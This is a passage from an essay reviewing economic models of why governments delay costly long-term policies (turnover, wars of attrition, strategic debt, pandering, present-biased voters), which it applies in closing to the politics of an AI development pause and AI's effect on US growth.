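Suppose evenly matched parties have a 0.5 chance of re-election, and acting raises it to 0.6. The lower threshold rises from 1.8 to 2.8, so both parties act immediately on a wider set of policies. At c = 4, the average delay in the mixed equilibrium falls from eight terms to about three. At c = 6, the payoff from acting rises from −0.5 to +0.04, which is just enough to make action possible. Action is still slow, because c = 6 is near the top of the middle range, where each party has the most reason to wait for the other. The upper threshold rises only to 6.0, so a ten-point electoral reward is too small to make either party adopt an all-or-nothing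 policy that costs 7.

The reward can also lengthen the delay. Suppose the larger party wins 70 percent of elections and c = 3.8. The smaller party would lose slightly by acting (1 − 3.8 + 2.7 = −0.1), so it never does, and the larger party therefore acts whenever it is in office. With the same ten-point reward, acting becomes worth about +0.3 to the smaller party. It would then act if the larger party did not, so the larger party can leave the policy to it. If the parties settle on the outcome in which only the smaller party acts, the chance of action in each term drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and the average delay grows from less than half a term to more than two terms. The earlier outcome is still possible, and the model does not determine which one the parties will reach.

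This assumes that voters see the policy's long-run benefit and credit the government for it. Furusawa and Lai think it is equally plausible that some voters react to the immediate cost. Adopting the policy would then lower a government's chance of re-election, and delays could get longer.

### Delay without turnover: the war of attrition over who pays

Governments may postpone costly policies for reasons unrelated to elections. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) sought to explain why countries let large deficits and high inflation continue for years when everybody agrees that they must end. In their model, a dispute over who will pay causes the delay.

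Two groups, such as labour and business, live with a deficit that the government finances partly by borrowing and partly by harmful taxes, of which inflation is the main example. To end the deficit, one group has to give in and accept more than half of the new taxes. Both groups suffer while they hold out, but each knows only its own suffering. As time passes and the other side does not give in, each group learns that its opponent is tougher than it might have been. A group gives in when one more moment of waiting costs as much as it can expect to gain:

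h(2s − 1)/r = γ(θ + ½ − s).

Here h is the chance per year that the other group gives in, s is the loser's share of the new taxes, r is the interest rate, γ is the fraction of government spending financed by harmful taxes, and θ is the group's own loss per unit of those taxes. The left side is the expected gain from holding out a little longer, and the right side is the cost.

Suppose r is 5 percent, γ is one half and θ is 1. If the loser pays 75 percent of the taxes, a group holds out until the other side's chance of giving in falls below about 3.8 percent a year. If the loser pays 90 percent, it holds out until that chance falls below 1.9 percent. The more unequal the burden, the longer the expected delay. If the groups would share the taxes equally, neither gains by waiting, so they settle immediately.

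France in the 1920s is the leading example. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 percent across the board. Conservatives wanted indirect taxes instead, Socialists wanted a levy on capital, and nothing was done for eighteen months while inflation rose sharply. Raymond Poincaré finally stabilized the franc in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled one of his from 1924. Alesina and Drazen take this as a sign that an old proposal had become acceptable with time. In Britain, where the Conservatives dominated, a large post-war deficit led to rapid stabilization on terms that suited their supporters.

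In both theories, delay comes from waiting for someone else to bear the cost, but the conditions for it differ. Alesina and Drazen's model requires groups that differ and are unsure about each other, since groups that knew they were identical would settle at once. In Furusawa and Lai's model, two identical parties that hide nothing from each other can wait forever, because the one in office always gives the most weight to its own term. Martinelli and Escorza find in *When Are Stabilizations Delayed?* that the expected delay is shorter if one group is known from the start to suffer more from it, and that accurate shared information may remove the delay altogether. In the turnover model, better information would have no effect on the delay of a policy that costs 6.

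The theories also differ on whether past delay affects later decisions. In the war of attrition over taxes, each side learns as it waits, so a deadlock can end even if circumstances don't change. In the stationary equilibria of the turnover model, a government's decision does not depend on how many earlier governments refused.

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the war of attrition on a large sample of countries. They found that governments were more likely to end large deficits and inflation in a crisis, soon after taking office, when their party had a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. A crisis makes holding out more harmful, as the war of attrition requires. The result on large majorities fits the war of attrition because such governments are harder to block, but it also fits the prediction about dominant parties because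 they may expect to stay in power longer, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Early action by new governments fits the turnover model if one party always acts and the other always waits, since the policy then passes as soon as the willing party takes over. It does not fit the mixed equilibrium, in which a re-elected government is as likely to act as a new one.

### How far to trust the model

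Furusawa and Lai call the fixed election odds in their basic version "clearly a limitation", because a government may well refuse a costly policy for fear of losing votes. The extension adds this motive only as a fixed reward for acting. No government in it loses votes for waiting, even if a disaster follows.

In the model, the cost and benefit also stay the same forever, and no later government can undo the policy. Waiting a term therefore loses that term's benefits but never makes the policy more costly or less effective. These assumptions fit a bridge reasonably well. They fit a growing public debt badly, because delay makes the eventual adjustment larger. They fit an AI pause even worse, because a later government could lift it and the danger might arrive before any government acts.

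The thresholds of 1.8 and 5.5 depend on the extreme assumption that α = 0. With α = 0.5, the middle range runs from about 3.1 to 7.8. With α = 0.9, it runs from 6.9 to 9.6, so evenly matched parties act at once on any policy that costs citizens less than about two-thirds of what it is worth. The model can therefore explain why governments neglect an *excellent* policy only if politicians care little about what happens under the other party.

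The model is hard to test mainly because it has many equilibria. At c = 4 the policy may pass within a term or two, wait eight terms on average, or be carried out one ninth at a time. At c = 8 it may never happen, or it may advance slowly as long as every government does its part. Long delay, gradual reform and sudden action after a change of government are all consistent with the model, so evidence about a single policy is a weak test of it. Comparing many governments would be more informative, because it could show whether those confident of staying in office carry out costly policies that insecure ones, facing similar costs and benefits, do not.

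## Debt and underinvestment as ways of constraining a successor

In Furusawa and Lai's game, an incumbent that doesn't enact a policy leaves its successor with the same choice it faced. In older models, the incumbent can limit what its successor can do, either by leaving debts that a later government must repay or by forgoing investments that would have given that government more resources. Economists call borrowing for this purpose *strategic debt*.

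The benchmark in these models is a government that is sure of staying in office. In *The Political Economy of Budget Deficits*, Alesina and Perotti (1994) describe such a government as borrowing in wars and recessions and repaying afterwards, so that it can keep tax rates steady. Taxes discourage work, and the harm grows faster than the tax rate, so steady rates do less damage than fluctuating ones. If the government's spending needs are constant, it balances the budget every year.

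### When the parties want different things

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that want different public goods. *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (Pettersson Lidbom, 2000) gives the example of a defence party and a welfare party. If the defence party borrows today, it spends the money on defence. If it wins the next election, it has to cut defence to repay the loan. If it loses, the welfare party cuts welfare, which the defence party cares little about. The defence party therefore gets all of the benefit of borrowing but expects to bear only part of the cost.

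Suppose there are two terms, with tax revenue of 10 in each and no interest or discounting. Each party values only its own good, and the value is the square root of what the government spends on it. An incumbent with a chance p of re-election that borrows b can expect

√(10 + b) + p√(10 − b).

This is highest when b = 10(1 − p²)/(1 + p²). A party certain of re-election borrows nothing. A party with even odds borrows 6, spends 16 now and leaves 4 for the next term, which is worth 5.0 to it, compared with 4.7 for a balanced budget.

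Before the first election, when each party has an even chance of governing in either term, both would prefer a rule against borrowing, because each could expect 3.2 under the rule and 3.0 without it. But whichever party won the election would then want to break the rule.

Disagreement is rarely so complete. The table shows how much an incumbent borrows when it also places some value on its rival's good.

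| Value of the rival's good, relative to the party's own | 25% chance of re-election | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Debt rises both with polarization and with the chance of defeat. As with present bias, neither has any effect without the other.

In the full model, governments can also raise taxes to repay debt, so some of the cost falls on everybody. Debt does not affect who wins, because both parties would respond to any inherited debt with the same taxes and total spending. The welfare party cannot win over defence voters with promises either, because those voters know what it will do in office. Alesina and Tabellini also study a version with no final period, in which governments pay interest on the debt but never have to repay it all. The bias towards debt remains,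 although they could prove this only when the parties have nearly even chances of winning.

They thought the model could explain the large US deficits of the 1980s, because the administration then wanted a different mix of spending from the governments before it and, presumably, after it. Alesina and Perotti consider a rival explanation in which no politician acts strategically. If people in 1980 expected a temporary military build-up to win the Cold War and allow lower military spending later, even an ideal government would have borrowed. Alesina and Perotti find this unconvincing, because almost any deficit can be justified by assuming the right expectations. The strategic explanation has a similar weakness, since it depends on what the administration believed about its successors.

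### When the parties disagree about how much to spend

Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that knows a higher-spending government will replace it. If the conservatives leave a debt, their successor has to raise taxes to repay it. That makes further spending more painful, so the successor spends less. But it also makes taxes too low now and too high later. What the conservatives do depends on how *stubborn* they are, meaning how much they care about their preferred level of spending compared with the harm from uneven taxes.

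A simple example reproduces this result. Suppose each party's loss in a term is

½[k(g − G)² + t²],

where g is spending, t is tax revenue, G is what the party would spend if taxes did no harm, and k is its stubbornness. The conservatives have k = 3 and G = 8, and their liberal successor has k = 1 and G = 26. If either party governed in both terms, it would balance the budget, with the conservatives spending 6 a term and the liberals 13.

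When the conservatives face a liberal successor, they spend 7 but collect only 3 in taxes, leaving a debt of 4. The liberals then collect 15, repay the debt and spend 11. In both terms, spending falls between the 6 that the conservatives would choose on their own and the 13 that the liberals would choose, as Persson and Svensson find in their model.

Suppose instead that the liberals govern first and are the stubborn ones, with k = 3 against the conservatives' 1. Setting G at 17.3 for the liberals and 12 for the conservatives keeps the amounts they would spend on their own at 13 and 6. Unlike the conservatives when they governed first, the liberals run a surplus of 4, collecting 16 in taxes and spending 12. The surplus makes spending less painful for the conservatives, who then spend 8 instead of 6.

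Stubbornness matters because an incumbent that expects high spending later also has a reason to save now, so that later taxes can stay lower. If the two parties are equally stubborn, this reason exactly offsets the conservatives' wish to restrain the liberals, and the conservatives balance the budget. If the conservatives are less stubborn than the liberals, they leave a surplus. Low-spending governments therefore do not always borrow.

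In Alesina and Tabellini's model, either party borrows more when it expects to lose. In Persson and Svensson's, whether it borrows more or less depends on who will succeed it. Pettersson Lidbom used this difference to test the two models on Swedish municipalities, and the results favour Persson and Svensson's. A government cautious about AI might similarly prepare differently for a permissive successor than for another cautious one.

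### Worthwhile investments that governments refuse

An incumbent can also shape the future by declining to invest. Besley and Coate's *Efficient Policy Choice in a Representative Democracy* (1995), later revised as *Sources of inefficiency in a representative democracy* (1998), gives three reasons why an elected government might refuse a public investment that could make everyone better off.

A government may underinvest because nobody can guarantee that its supporters will share the gains if it loses office. Suppose half of a country's citizens have low earnings and half have high earnings. A government of low earners taxes all income and shares it equally, while a government of high earners taxes nothing. An investment costs 3 per citizen now and raises each high earner's income by 8 next term, an average gain of 4 per citizen. If low earners are in office now, each will receive 4 next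 term if they stay in power and nothing if they lose it. With even odds, each expects to receive 2, which is less than the cost of 3, so they don't invest. They would invest if they were certain to stay in power.

The incumbent bears an immediate cost in that example, but in Besley and Coate's other two, the incumbent refuses the investment even though it is free.

The second reason is that an investment may change what a later government wants. Suppose 50 percent of citizens are poor, with a productivity of 1, 5 percent are middle class, with a productivity of 2, and 45 percent are rich, with a productivity of 4. A free programme would raise middle-class productivity to 2.5. The next election will be a tie between a poor candidate and a middle-class candidate whom the rich support. Middle-class citizens have less to gain from redistribution when they earn more, so the programme would cut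 the tax rate that a middle-class government chooses from 33 to 18 percent. It would leave a poor citizen 23 percent worse off under that government and only about 1 percent better off under a poor one, so a poor incumbent turns it down.

The third reason is that an investment may change who wins elections. Suppose half of the citizens earn 20 and the rest earn 10. Each half has an even chance of winning, and the low earners again share out all income equally if they win. They therefore get 15 if they win and 10 if they lose, or 12.5 on average. A free training programme would raise the earnings of two-fifths of the low earners to 17. These workers would then do better without redistribution and would vote with the high earners, leaving the remaining low earners with 10 for certain. An incumbent from that remaining group would refuse the programme, although it directly harms nobody.

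The parties could avoid all three refusals by agreeing that the incumbent will invest and later governments will compensate the losers. Besley and Coate point out that this works only if later governments honor the agreement and voters keep electing governments that do. They expect the second and third reasons to matter more for large reforms, which can shift a whole country's incomes and alliances, than for a single bridge or school.

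These refusals differ from procrastination. In Furusawa and Lai's model, an incumbent that refuses a costly policy would be glad if its successor carried it out. The low earners who turn down the training programme would presumably not want a later government to introduce it either, because it would still end their chance of winning elections.

### Taxes that leave less to inherit

*Barriers to investment in polarized societies* (Azzimonti, 2009) extends the argument to private investment. In its model, two parties represent two regions, and the winner spends only on its own region's public goods, such as parks and schools. The government pays for them by taxing investment, so spending more today leaves less capital to tax tomorrow. An incumbent that may lose office worries less about this, because its rival would spend the future revenue in the other region.

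Azzimonti measures polarization by the weight that citizens place on regional public goods, as opposed to private consumption. In one worked example, firms and households would invest 30 percent of output without taxes.

| Weight on regional goods | Chance of re-election | Public spending, % of output | Private investment, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 10.2 | 19.8 |
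| 0.4 | 100% | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 16.2 | 13.8 |

Turnover reduces investment, more so when polarization is greater, but the effect here is only 0.7 to 1.7 percent of output. Most of the difference between the first row and the last would occur even under a permanent government. The measure of polarization is also debatable, because the weight on regional goods would rise if citizens wanted better public services. Spending would then rise even if the regions disagreed no more than before.

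Turnover can also increase investment. *Irreversibility, Complementarity, and the Dynamics of Public Good Provision* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) models two parties, one of which values a public good such as a clean environment more than the other does. Either party can invest in technology that makes the good cheaper to provide, and the next government then provides more of it, whoever wins. An incumbent that expects to lose therefore has an extra reason to invest, which can outweigh its reluctance to leave resources to a rival if the parties do not disagree too much.

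If the parties disagree strongly about a good's value, the outcome depends on whether the rival can undo the investment. When it cannot, the party that values the good more invests more than it otherwise would, and both parties end up providing more of the good. Chen and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why tax credits for renewable energy survived the first Trump administration when many environmental rules did not. Earlier investment had made the technology cheaper, so the subsidies bought more.

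### When disagreement leads governments to save

Alesina and Tabellini themselves noticed a weakness in the case for strategic debt. If each party values both public goods to some extent, a government likely to lose may save instead of borrowing. Prosperi and Roberto Pancrazi argue in *Essays on the Political Economy of Debt in Emerging Countries* (Prosperi, 2015) that saving is the more plausible outcome. In their model the parties disagree about how to divide money between groups of citizens, but the logic is the same.

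The result depends on *risk aversion*, the economists' term for how quickly the value of extra money falls as spending rises. Risk aversion also decides whether disagreement over the budget produces present bias. In the square-root example it is 0.5, and the incumbent borrows 3.5 when the odds of re-election are even and each party values spending on the other side a fifth as much as spending on its own. With a risk aversion of 1, the same incumbent borrows nothing, and with a risk aversion of 2 it saves 0.7. If risk aversion stays at 2 and the chance of re-election falls to 25 percent, it saves 1.0.

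Whether the incumbent spends or saves depends on whether an extra unit of public money is worth more to its party in office or in opposition. The party's supporters value each unit they receive more when it is in opposition, but the rival government passes on only part of any extra money. With a risk aversion of 0.5, the opposition's supporters get less than 4 percent of it, so the incumbent prefers to spend the money now. With a risk aversion of 2, a government shares much more evenly and the opposition's supporters get 31 percent, which is enough to make money more valuable in opposition. The incumbent then saves as insurance against losing. Greater polarization strengthens this motive, which also reverses the model's prediction about polarization.

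Most estimates of risk aversion are above 1, and Prosperi takes this as strong evidence against the borrowing result. But these estimates come largely from household saving and financial markets, so they may be a poor guide to how a party values defence or welfare.

Borrowing can also return when risk aversion is high. If a party places no value on its rival's priorities, it will leave the rival's supporters with nothing, or with whatever minimum the law requires. All extra money would then go to the governing side, so the opposition would have little reason to want it saved. Alesina and Tabellini find that such minimums are more likely to bind when the parties are further apart.

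Prosperi and Pancrazi restore the incentive to borrow in a second version of their model, where voters are more likely to re-elect a government if consumption has been high. Borrowing before an election therefore improves the incumbent's chances. The more the parties disagree about who should get the money, the more an incumbent has to lose by leaving office and the more it may borrow to stay. Evidence across countries fits this account. In *Transparency, political conflict, and debt*, Pancrazi and Prosperi (2020) find that the combination of political conflict and institutional transparency is significantly related to debt, although neither is by itself.

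## Elections that reward visible short-term results

A government that borrows before an election to raise consumption is trying to improve its odds of winning. Most of the earlier models leave out this motive, which can by itself bias policy toward the short term. An incumbent that cares about the country just as much when its rival governs may still neglect a policy with late benefits because the policy would lose votes now.

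### Short memories and unseen competence

In William Nordhaus's 1975 model, voters' memories of the economy fade, and high unemployment gradually lowers the inflation that people expect. The government therefore accepts high unemployment early in its term and stimulates the economy before the election. Much of the resulting inflation comes after the vote.

Findley (2015), in *Hyperbolic Memory Discounting and the Political Business Cycle*, calculates how large these cycles would be. If voters' memories fade at a constant rate, unemployment swings between 4 and 11 percent every four years when they forget slowly, and between 4 and an absurd 95 percent when they forget fast. Psychologists have found that recent memories fade faster than old ones. When the model uses that pattern, the swing is just under 3 percentage points, close to the average swing of 3.4 points in American recessions since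 1948. This makes the theory more believable but does not confirm it, and a survey Findley cites found about as much evidence against such cycles as for them.

The model predicts that an incumbent will take a painful precaution early in the term rather than leave it to a successor. If voters forget half of any pain each year, 6 units of pain in the first year of a four-year term count for only 0.75 at the election, while the same pain in the last year counts in full. Acting early helps the incumbent only if the pain ends well before the vote. A general preference for caution makes no difference here, because voters judge the conditions they have lived through and cannot feel a lower risk of catastrophe.

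Kenneth Rogoff's 1990 model gives a similar result with fully rational voters. They want to keep a competent government, which can deliver more with the same revenue, but they learn how competent it is only after a delay. To prove its competence before the election, a competent government cuts taxes or increases visible spending, and reduces investment that voters would notice only later. A less competent government would have to give up too much to match it. Voters therefore identify the competent government correctly but lose some worthwhile investment. A long-term safety programme is a poor way to prove competence, even to voters who want one, because its results come too late.

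### Why incumbents underinvest when voters see only results

Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013), in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, assume that even the incumbent does not know its own ability. Results in its first term are

y = θ + e − i + ε,

where θ is ability, e is the contribution of effort, i is investment in long-term policies and ε is luck. The investment returns f(i) next term, whoever governs. Voters see only y, and they re-elect the incumbent if y is at least what they would expect from a politician of average ability. Each unit of investment lowers y by one unit, so it makes the incumbent look less able.

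The incumbent invests up to the point where

δf′(i) = 1 + δgR.

Here f′(i) is the return on the last unit invested, R is the value of another term in office, and g is the fall in the chance of re-election for each extra unit invested. Citizens would be best off if the incumbent invested until δf′(i) = 1. The extra term in the incumbent's condition, δgR, is the expected electoral loss from investing one more unit. It leads the incumbent to require a higher return and, because returns diminish, to invest less.

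Voters know that incumbents underinvest and allow for it, so the incumbent's chance of re-election is one half, the same as if every incumbent invested the right amount. But an incumbent that invested more than voters expected would get weaker short-term results, and voters would attribute them to low ability. Bonfiglioli and Gancia cite a remark by Jean-Claude Juncker, a former prime minister of Luxembourg, that leaders all know which policies are needed but not how to win the next election after adopting them.

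Their surprising result is that uncertainty reduces the problem. In the model,

g = 1/√(2π(σ_θ² + σ_ε²)),

where σ_θ² and σ_ε² are the variances of ability and luck. When results vary widely, a small sacrifice is unlikely to decide whether the incumbent meets the voters' standard, so it has less reason to avoid one. The table shows the effect when δ = 0.9, R = 10 and the return on investment rises with its square root.

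| Standard deviation of results | Re-election chance lost per extra unit invested | Investment, % of the best level for citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 points | 13 |
| 4 | 10 points | 28 |
| 8 | 5 points | 48 |
| 16 | 2.5 points | 67 |

More uncertainty is not always good for citizens, because it gives the incumbent less reason to work hard. If the uncertainty comes from luck, voters also find it harder to tell which politicians are worth keeping.

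Bonfiglioli and Gancia find some support in data from 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000. Governments reduced their deficits by about 0.35 percent of GDP more for each additional percentage point of economic volatility, on their measure, over the previous five years. The result holds after they account for growth and fiscal crises. The evidence is indirect because governments publish their deficits, while the model concerns policies that voters cannot see. Governments may also have saved after volatile years simply as a precaution.

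In Furusawa and Lai's turnover model, a leader who cannot run again has the strongest present bias, because all later benefits will arrive under another leader. But in Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, the same leader invests exactly the right amount, because he or she has no election left to win and values later benefits as any citizen does. Bonfiglioli and Gancia still recommend a one-term limit only in special cases, since it also removes the reward for effort and the chance to keep good leaders.

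The bias shrinks if voters can see the policy as well as the results. Suppose there is a one in two chance that most voters know how much the government has invested. The electoral penalty is then half as large, and in the second row of the table investment rises from 28 to 48 percent of the best level. If voters always know, the bias disappears. An AI pause would be hard to miss, so in this model an incumbent has little reason to avoid announcing one. But the benefit of a pause depends on the safety research done during it, and voters who favour caution could get a real pause with too little money for that research.

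### Pandering: when voters see the policy but not whether it is right

A government may also adopt a policy that voters currently favour even when it has reason to think the policy is worse for them. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of Earl Warren, who as governor of California in 1950 faced a challenger campaigning against communist influence. Warren backed a law requiring state employees to swear that they were not communists, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university teachers. His later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

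Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, study an official who knows which of two policies is right. Voters know only which is more likely to be right, and that policy is the popular one. They are also unsure whether the official shares their aims. If we set the official's satisfaction from making the choice she believes in at 1, another term is worth V to her.

If voters learn nothing about the policy before the election, an official with V above 1 always chooses the popular policy. If V is below 1, she follows her own view, and voters remove her if she makes the unpopular choice, because it suggests that she does not share their aims.

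Now suppose voters have a chance q of discovering before the election whether she chose correctly. An official who knows that the unpopular policy is right gets 1 + qV from choosing it, since she keeps her job only if voters find out. Choosing the popular policy gives her (1 − q)V, since she keeps her job unless they find out. She panders if V(1 − 2q) is at least 1. If V is 3, she panders when voters have less than a one in three chance of learning the truth. When the chance is higher, even an official with different aims chooses the right policy, because she expects voters to find out.

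Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials should make technical decisions whose results take a long time to appear. Elected officials have too little reason to find out which choice is right, because they need only an opinion poll to find out which is popular. But they may do better on the most important decisions. If making the right choice about a war is more than three times as satisfying as usual, an official whose V is normally 3 stops pandering. The same could be true of a decision about human extinction, though less so for a politician who wants public credit for a success that the public cannot see.

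Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a related model, *Leadership and Pandering*, in 2001. In their model, voters want to know whether a leader is well informed, rather than whether she shares their aims. Whether she panders depends partly on how close the race is. A leader who is far ahead can survive an unpopular choice unless events prove it wrong, and one who is far behind will lose unless events prove her right, so both do best to follow their own information. A leader in a close race has the strongest reason to follow public opinion.

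Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 budget proposals that American presidents made between 1972 and 1999. According to Newswise, they found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. This pattern fits the pandering model better than the turnover models, in which the leader with the worst prospects is the least willing to make sacrifices for the future. However, the study covers proposals rather than enacted policies, and a president who expects Congress to reject a proposal risks little by making it.

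Better reporting usually reduces pandering by helping voters learn the truth. But commentators make mistakes, and as Snyder explains, Shotts and Scott Ashworth found that a leader may reject a sound but unpopular policy for fear that the media will wrongly condemn it.

### A precaution whose success is invisible

In Ashworth and Shotts's model, voters re-elect a leader who makes the popular choice unless it is proved wrong. A leader who makes the unpopular choice wins re-election only if it is proved right. This rule especially discourages unpopular precautions, because the absence of a disaster does not prove that the government prevented one.

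A hypothetical incumbent values another term at 3 and making the right choice at 1. She knows whether the danger is real. If it is real and she does nothing, disaster has a 40 percent chance of striking before the election. If it is not real, scientists have a 40 percent chance of proving this before the election, but only if she has not acted.

| The precaution is | The danger is | Value of acting | Value of not acting | The incumbent |
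|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpopular | real | 1.0 | 1.8 | does nothing |
| unpopular | not real | 0 | 4.0 | does nothing |
| popular | real | 4.0 | 0 | acts |
| popular | not real | 3.0 | 2.2 | acts |

In the first row, the incumbent knows that disaster is coming but does nothing. Acting would give her the satisfaction of being right, worth 1, but lose her the election, while doing nothing gives her a 60 percent chance of winning, worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If voters had a 40 percent chance of discovering that the precaution had worked, acting would be worth 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, and she would act. Because success is invisible, she acts only if the chance of disaster before the election is above two-thirds. If success could be visible, and proof of it were as likely as disaster, the threshold would be one-third.

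If voters favour caution, the prediction is that the incumbent acts at once instead of postponing, even in the last row, where she knows that the precaution is useless. Once she has acted, voters will never find out whether the precaution was needed. Public opinion therefore matters a great deal, and *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support for prevention among American voters.

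Pandering does not postpone even an unpopular precaution forever, because a leader who cannot run again has no reason to pander. If she believes in the precaution, she will carry it out in her last term. Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, show that voters may prefer such a leader to a newcomer because she will not pander, even if they know that her aims differ from theirs. Where re-election pressure mainly discourages corruption or laziness, they prefer the newcomer.

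### When prevention looks like waste

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, explain why even popular precautions may be risky for an incumbent. In their model, voters are rational and certain that governments spend too little on preventing disasters. They still re-elect incumbents at very high rates, and they would punish one who spent more, because they do not know the incumbent's motives and suspect that extra spending on prevention is waste.

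This suspicion can sustain itself. Suppose 80 percent of politicians are honest and the rest would use a flood-defence budget to reward their friends. If honest politicians ask for a large budget 10 percent of the time and dishonest ones 90 percent of the time, only 31 percent of those who ask are honest. Voters would do better with a random challenger, who has an 80 percent chance of being honest. Honest politicians see this and keep their budgets small, which is why a large budget looks suspicious. If they asked for large budgets as often as the dishonest ones do, voters would learn nothing from the request and have no reason to punish it.

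Voters in this model can therefore favour caution and still vote against the politician who provides it. They need a way to check where the money goes. Maskin and Tirole (2014), in *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, find something similar when governments spend money on interest groups to win their votes. Deficits grow if voters cannot easily see how the spending affects them, but officials may show restraint if voters can. An AI pause does not itself give anyone a contract, so voters would more easily suspect its exemptions and research grants, especially if they went to companies close to the government.

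### Voters who are impatient themselves

The voters in the models by Rogoff, by Bonfiglioli and Gancia, and by Gailmard and Patty lack information, but they can be entirely patient. If voters are instead present-biased, a government can neglect the future by giving them what they want.

Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv (2015), in *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters*, study voters who know they are present-biased. Suppose each voter has 10 to spend over two future terms, with a present bias of β = 0.5, no other discounting and logarithmic utility. In advance, she wants to spend 5 in each term, but when the first term comes, she will want to spend 6.7 and leave only 3.3. She therefore locks 5 away beforehand in an account she cannot open until the second term.

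Then, at an election, both candidates offer voters cash that the government will borrow now and recover through taxes later, and everybody votes for it. Voters who foresee this lock away more of their savings, but then they want even more public borrowing when the election comes. If the law limits public debt to 5 per person or less, the government borrows up to the limit, but voters have planned for this and still spend 5 in each term. If the limit is above 6.7, they spend 6.7 in the first term and 3.3 in the second, as if they had never locked anything away.

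Present-biased voters who favour caution would support a law that schedules an AI pause for the next term, then vote for a candidate who promised to repeal it. A rule that is hard to change could help, as the debt limit does. But the voters who most need such a rule are also the least likely to keep it. Arawatari and Ono (2019), in *Public debt rule breaking by time-inconsistent voters*, find that countries with a strong present bias break their debt rules even when doing so brings extra costs.

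Present bias may not matter over a whole term of office, since most experiments compare rewards available now with rewards a few weeks away. Bisin and colleagues reply that governments respond to opinion polls between elections, and that surveys find similar behaviour over longer periods. In one survey, about 1,000 people compared costly plans for cleaner water that would begin in different years, and their answers fitted quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A pause would raise a similar question, though the respondents did not actually have to pay.

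A government can be present-biased even if none of its citizens is. Jackson and Yariv (2014) prove in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* that this always happens when a government adds up the welfare of people with different constant discount factors. Suppose the pause lowers welfare by 6 and raises it by 10 one term later, and that half the citizens are patient and the other half very impatient.

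| | Pause now | Pause next term |
|---|---|---|
| Patient citizens (δ = 0.9) | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Impatient citizens (δ = 0.2) | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +0.95 |

Patient citizens want the pause now, and impatient citizens never want it. Pausing next term is nobody's first choice, but it has the highest average value across citizens. Impatient citizens hardly care about a cost that comes next term, so the patient citizens' support for a pause outweighs their opposition. When next term arrives, the impatient citizens care about the cost again, and the average value of an immediate pause returns to −0.5.

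The reversal happens because the government recalculates every term, giving each group's present feelings equal weight. It would carry out the pause if it kept to its original calculation, but an elected government has to answer to voters as they feel at the time, so recalculation is the more realistic assumption. Laboratory subjects behave similarly. When Jackson and Yariv asked subjects to choose on behalf of a group, three quarters showed present bias and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

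With these numbers, the government keeps favouring a pause next term but refusing one now if between 23 and 57 percent of citizens are patient. Under a simple majority vote, citizens would instead choose a pause now if more than half of them were patient, and otherwise reject it at any date. Jackson and Yariv (2015) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that, with a wider range of discount factors, voting can lead a group to prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

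## What changes when the costly policy is an AI pause

Furusawa and Lai had bridges, flood defences and pension reforms in mind. An AI pause resembles these policies because the government that imposes it bears the burden immediately, while the benefits continue under later governments. But a pause breaks several of the model's assumptions. Defeated politicians would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, the danger may arrive before the next election, and a pause may become more burdensome or less useful while governments wait.

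Searches in December 2026 found no published model that combines electoral turnover with an AI pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyzes when a leading country and a trailing country would each benefit from pausing. In some cases both pause, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races, but the model treats each country as a single player that never faces an election. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) includes changes of government, but it is about a successor that exploits the AI-run administration it inherits.

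The thresholds and worked examples below are original calculations, except where a source is cited. They use Furusawa and Lai's model with even election odds and δ = 0.9, changing one assumption at a time. A pause costs c and brings a benefit of 1 per term, worth 10 in total to citizens. In the unmodified model, parties act at once if c is below 1.8 and never act if it is above 5.5.

### What the incumbent would give up

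The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The government had first estimated 3.4 percent, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reported that AI investment was one reason for the upward revision. A president reading that news might conclude that a pause would wreck the economy.

The effect on output is much smaller than the investment figures suggest, because the United States imports much of the equipment. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that computer and software investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The balance changes from quarter to quarter. The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that the national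 accounts have no line for AI, so any estimate depends on which spending it includes. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they estimate that AI's net contribution in the first quarter was about 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of growth.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom alone has cumulatively raised US output by about 0.3 percent. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it has raised output by 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. In the model, an end to both booms would have roughly the same effects in reverse, but faster.

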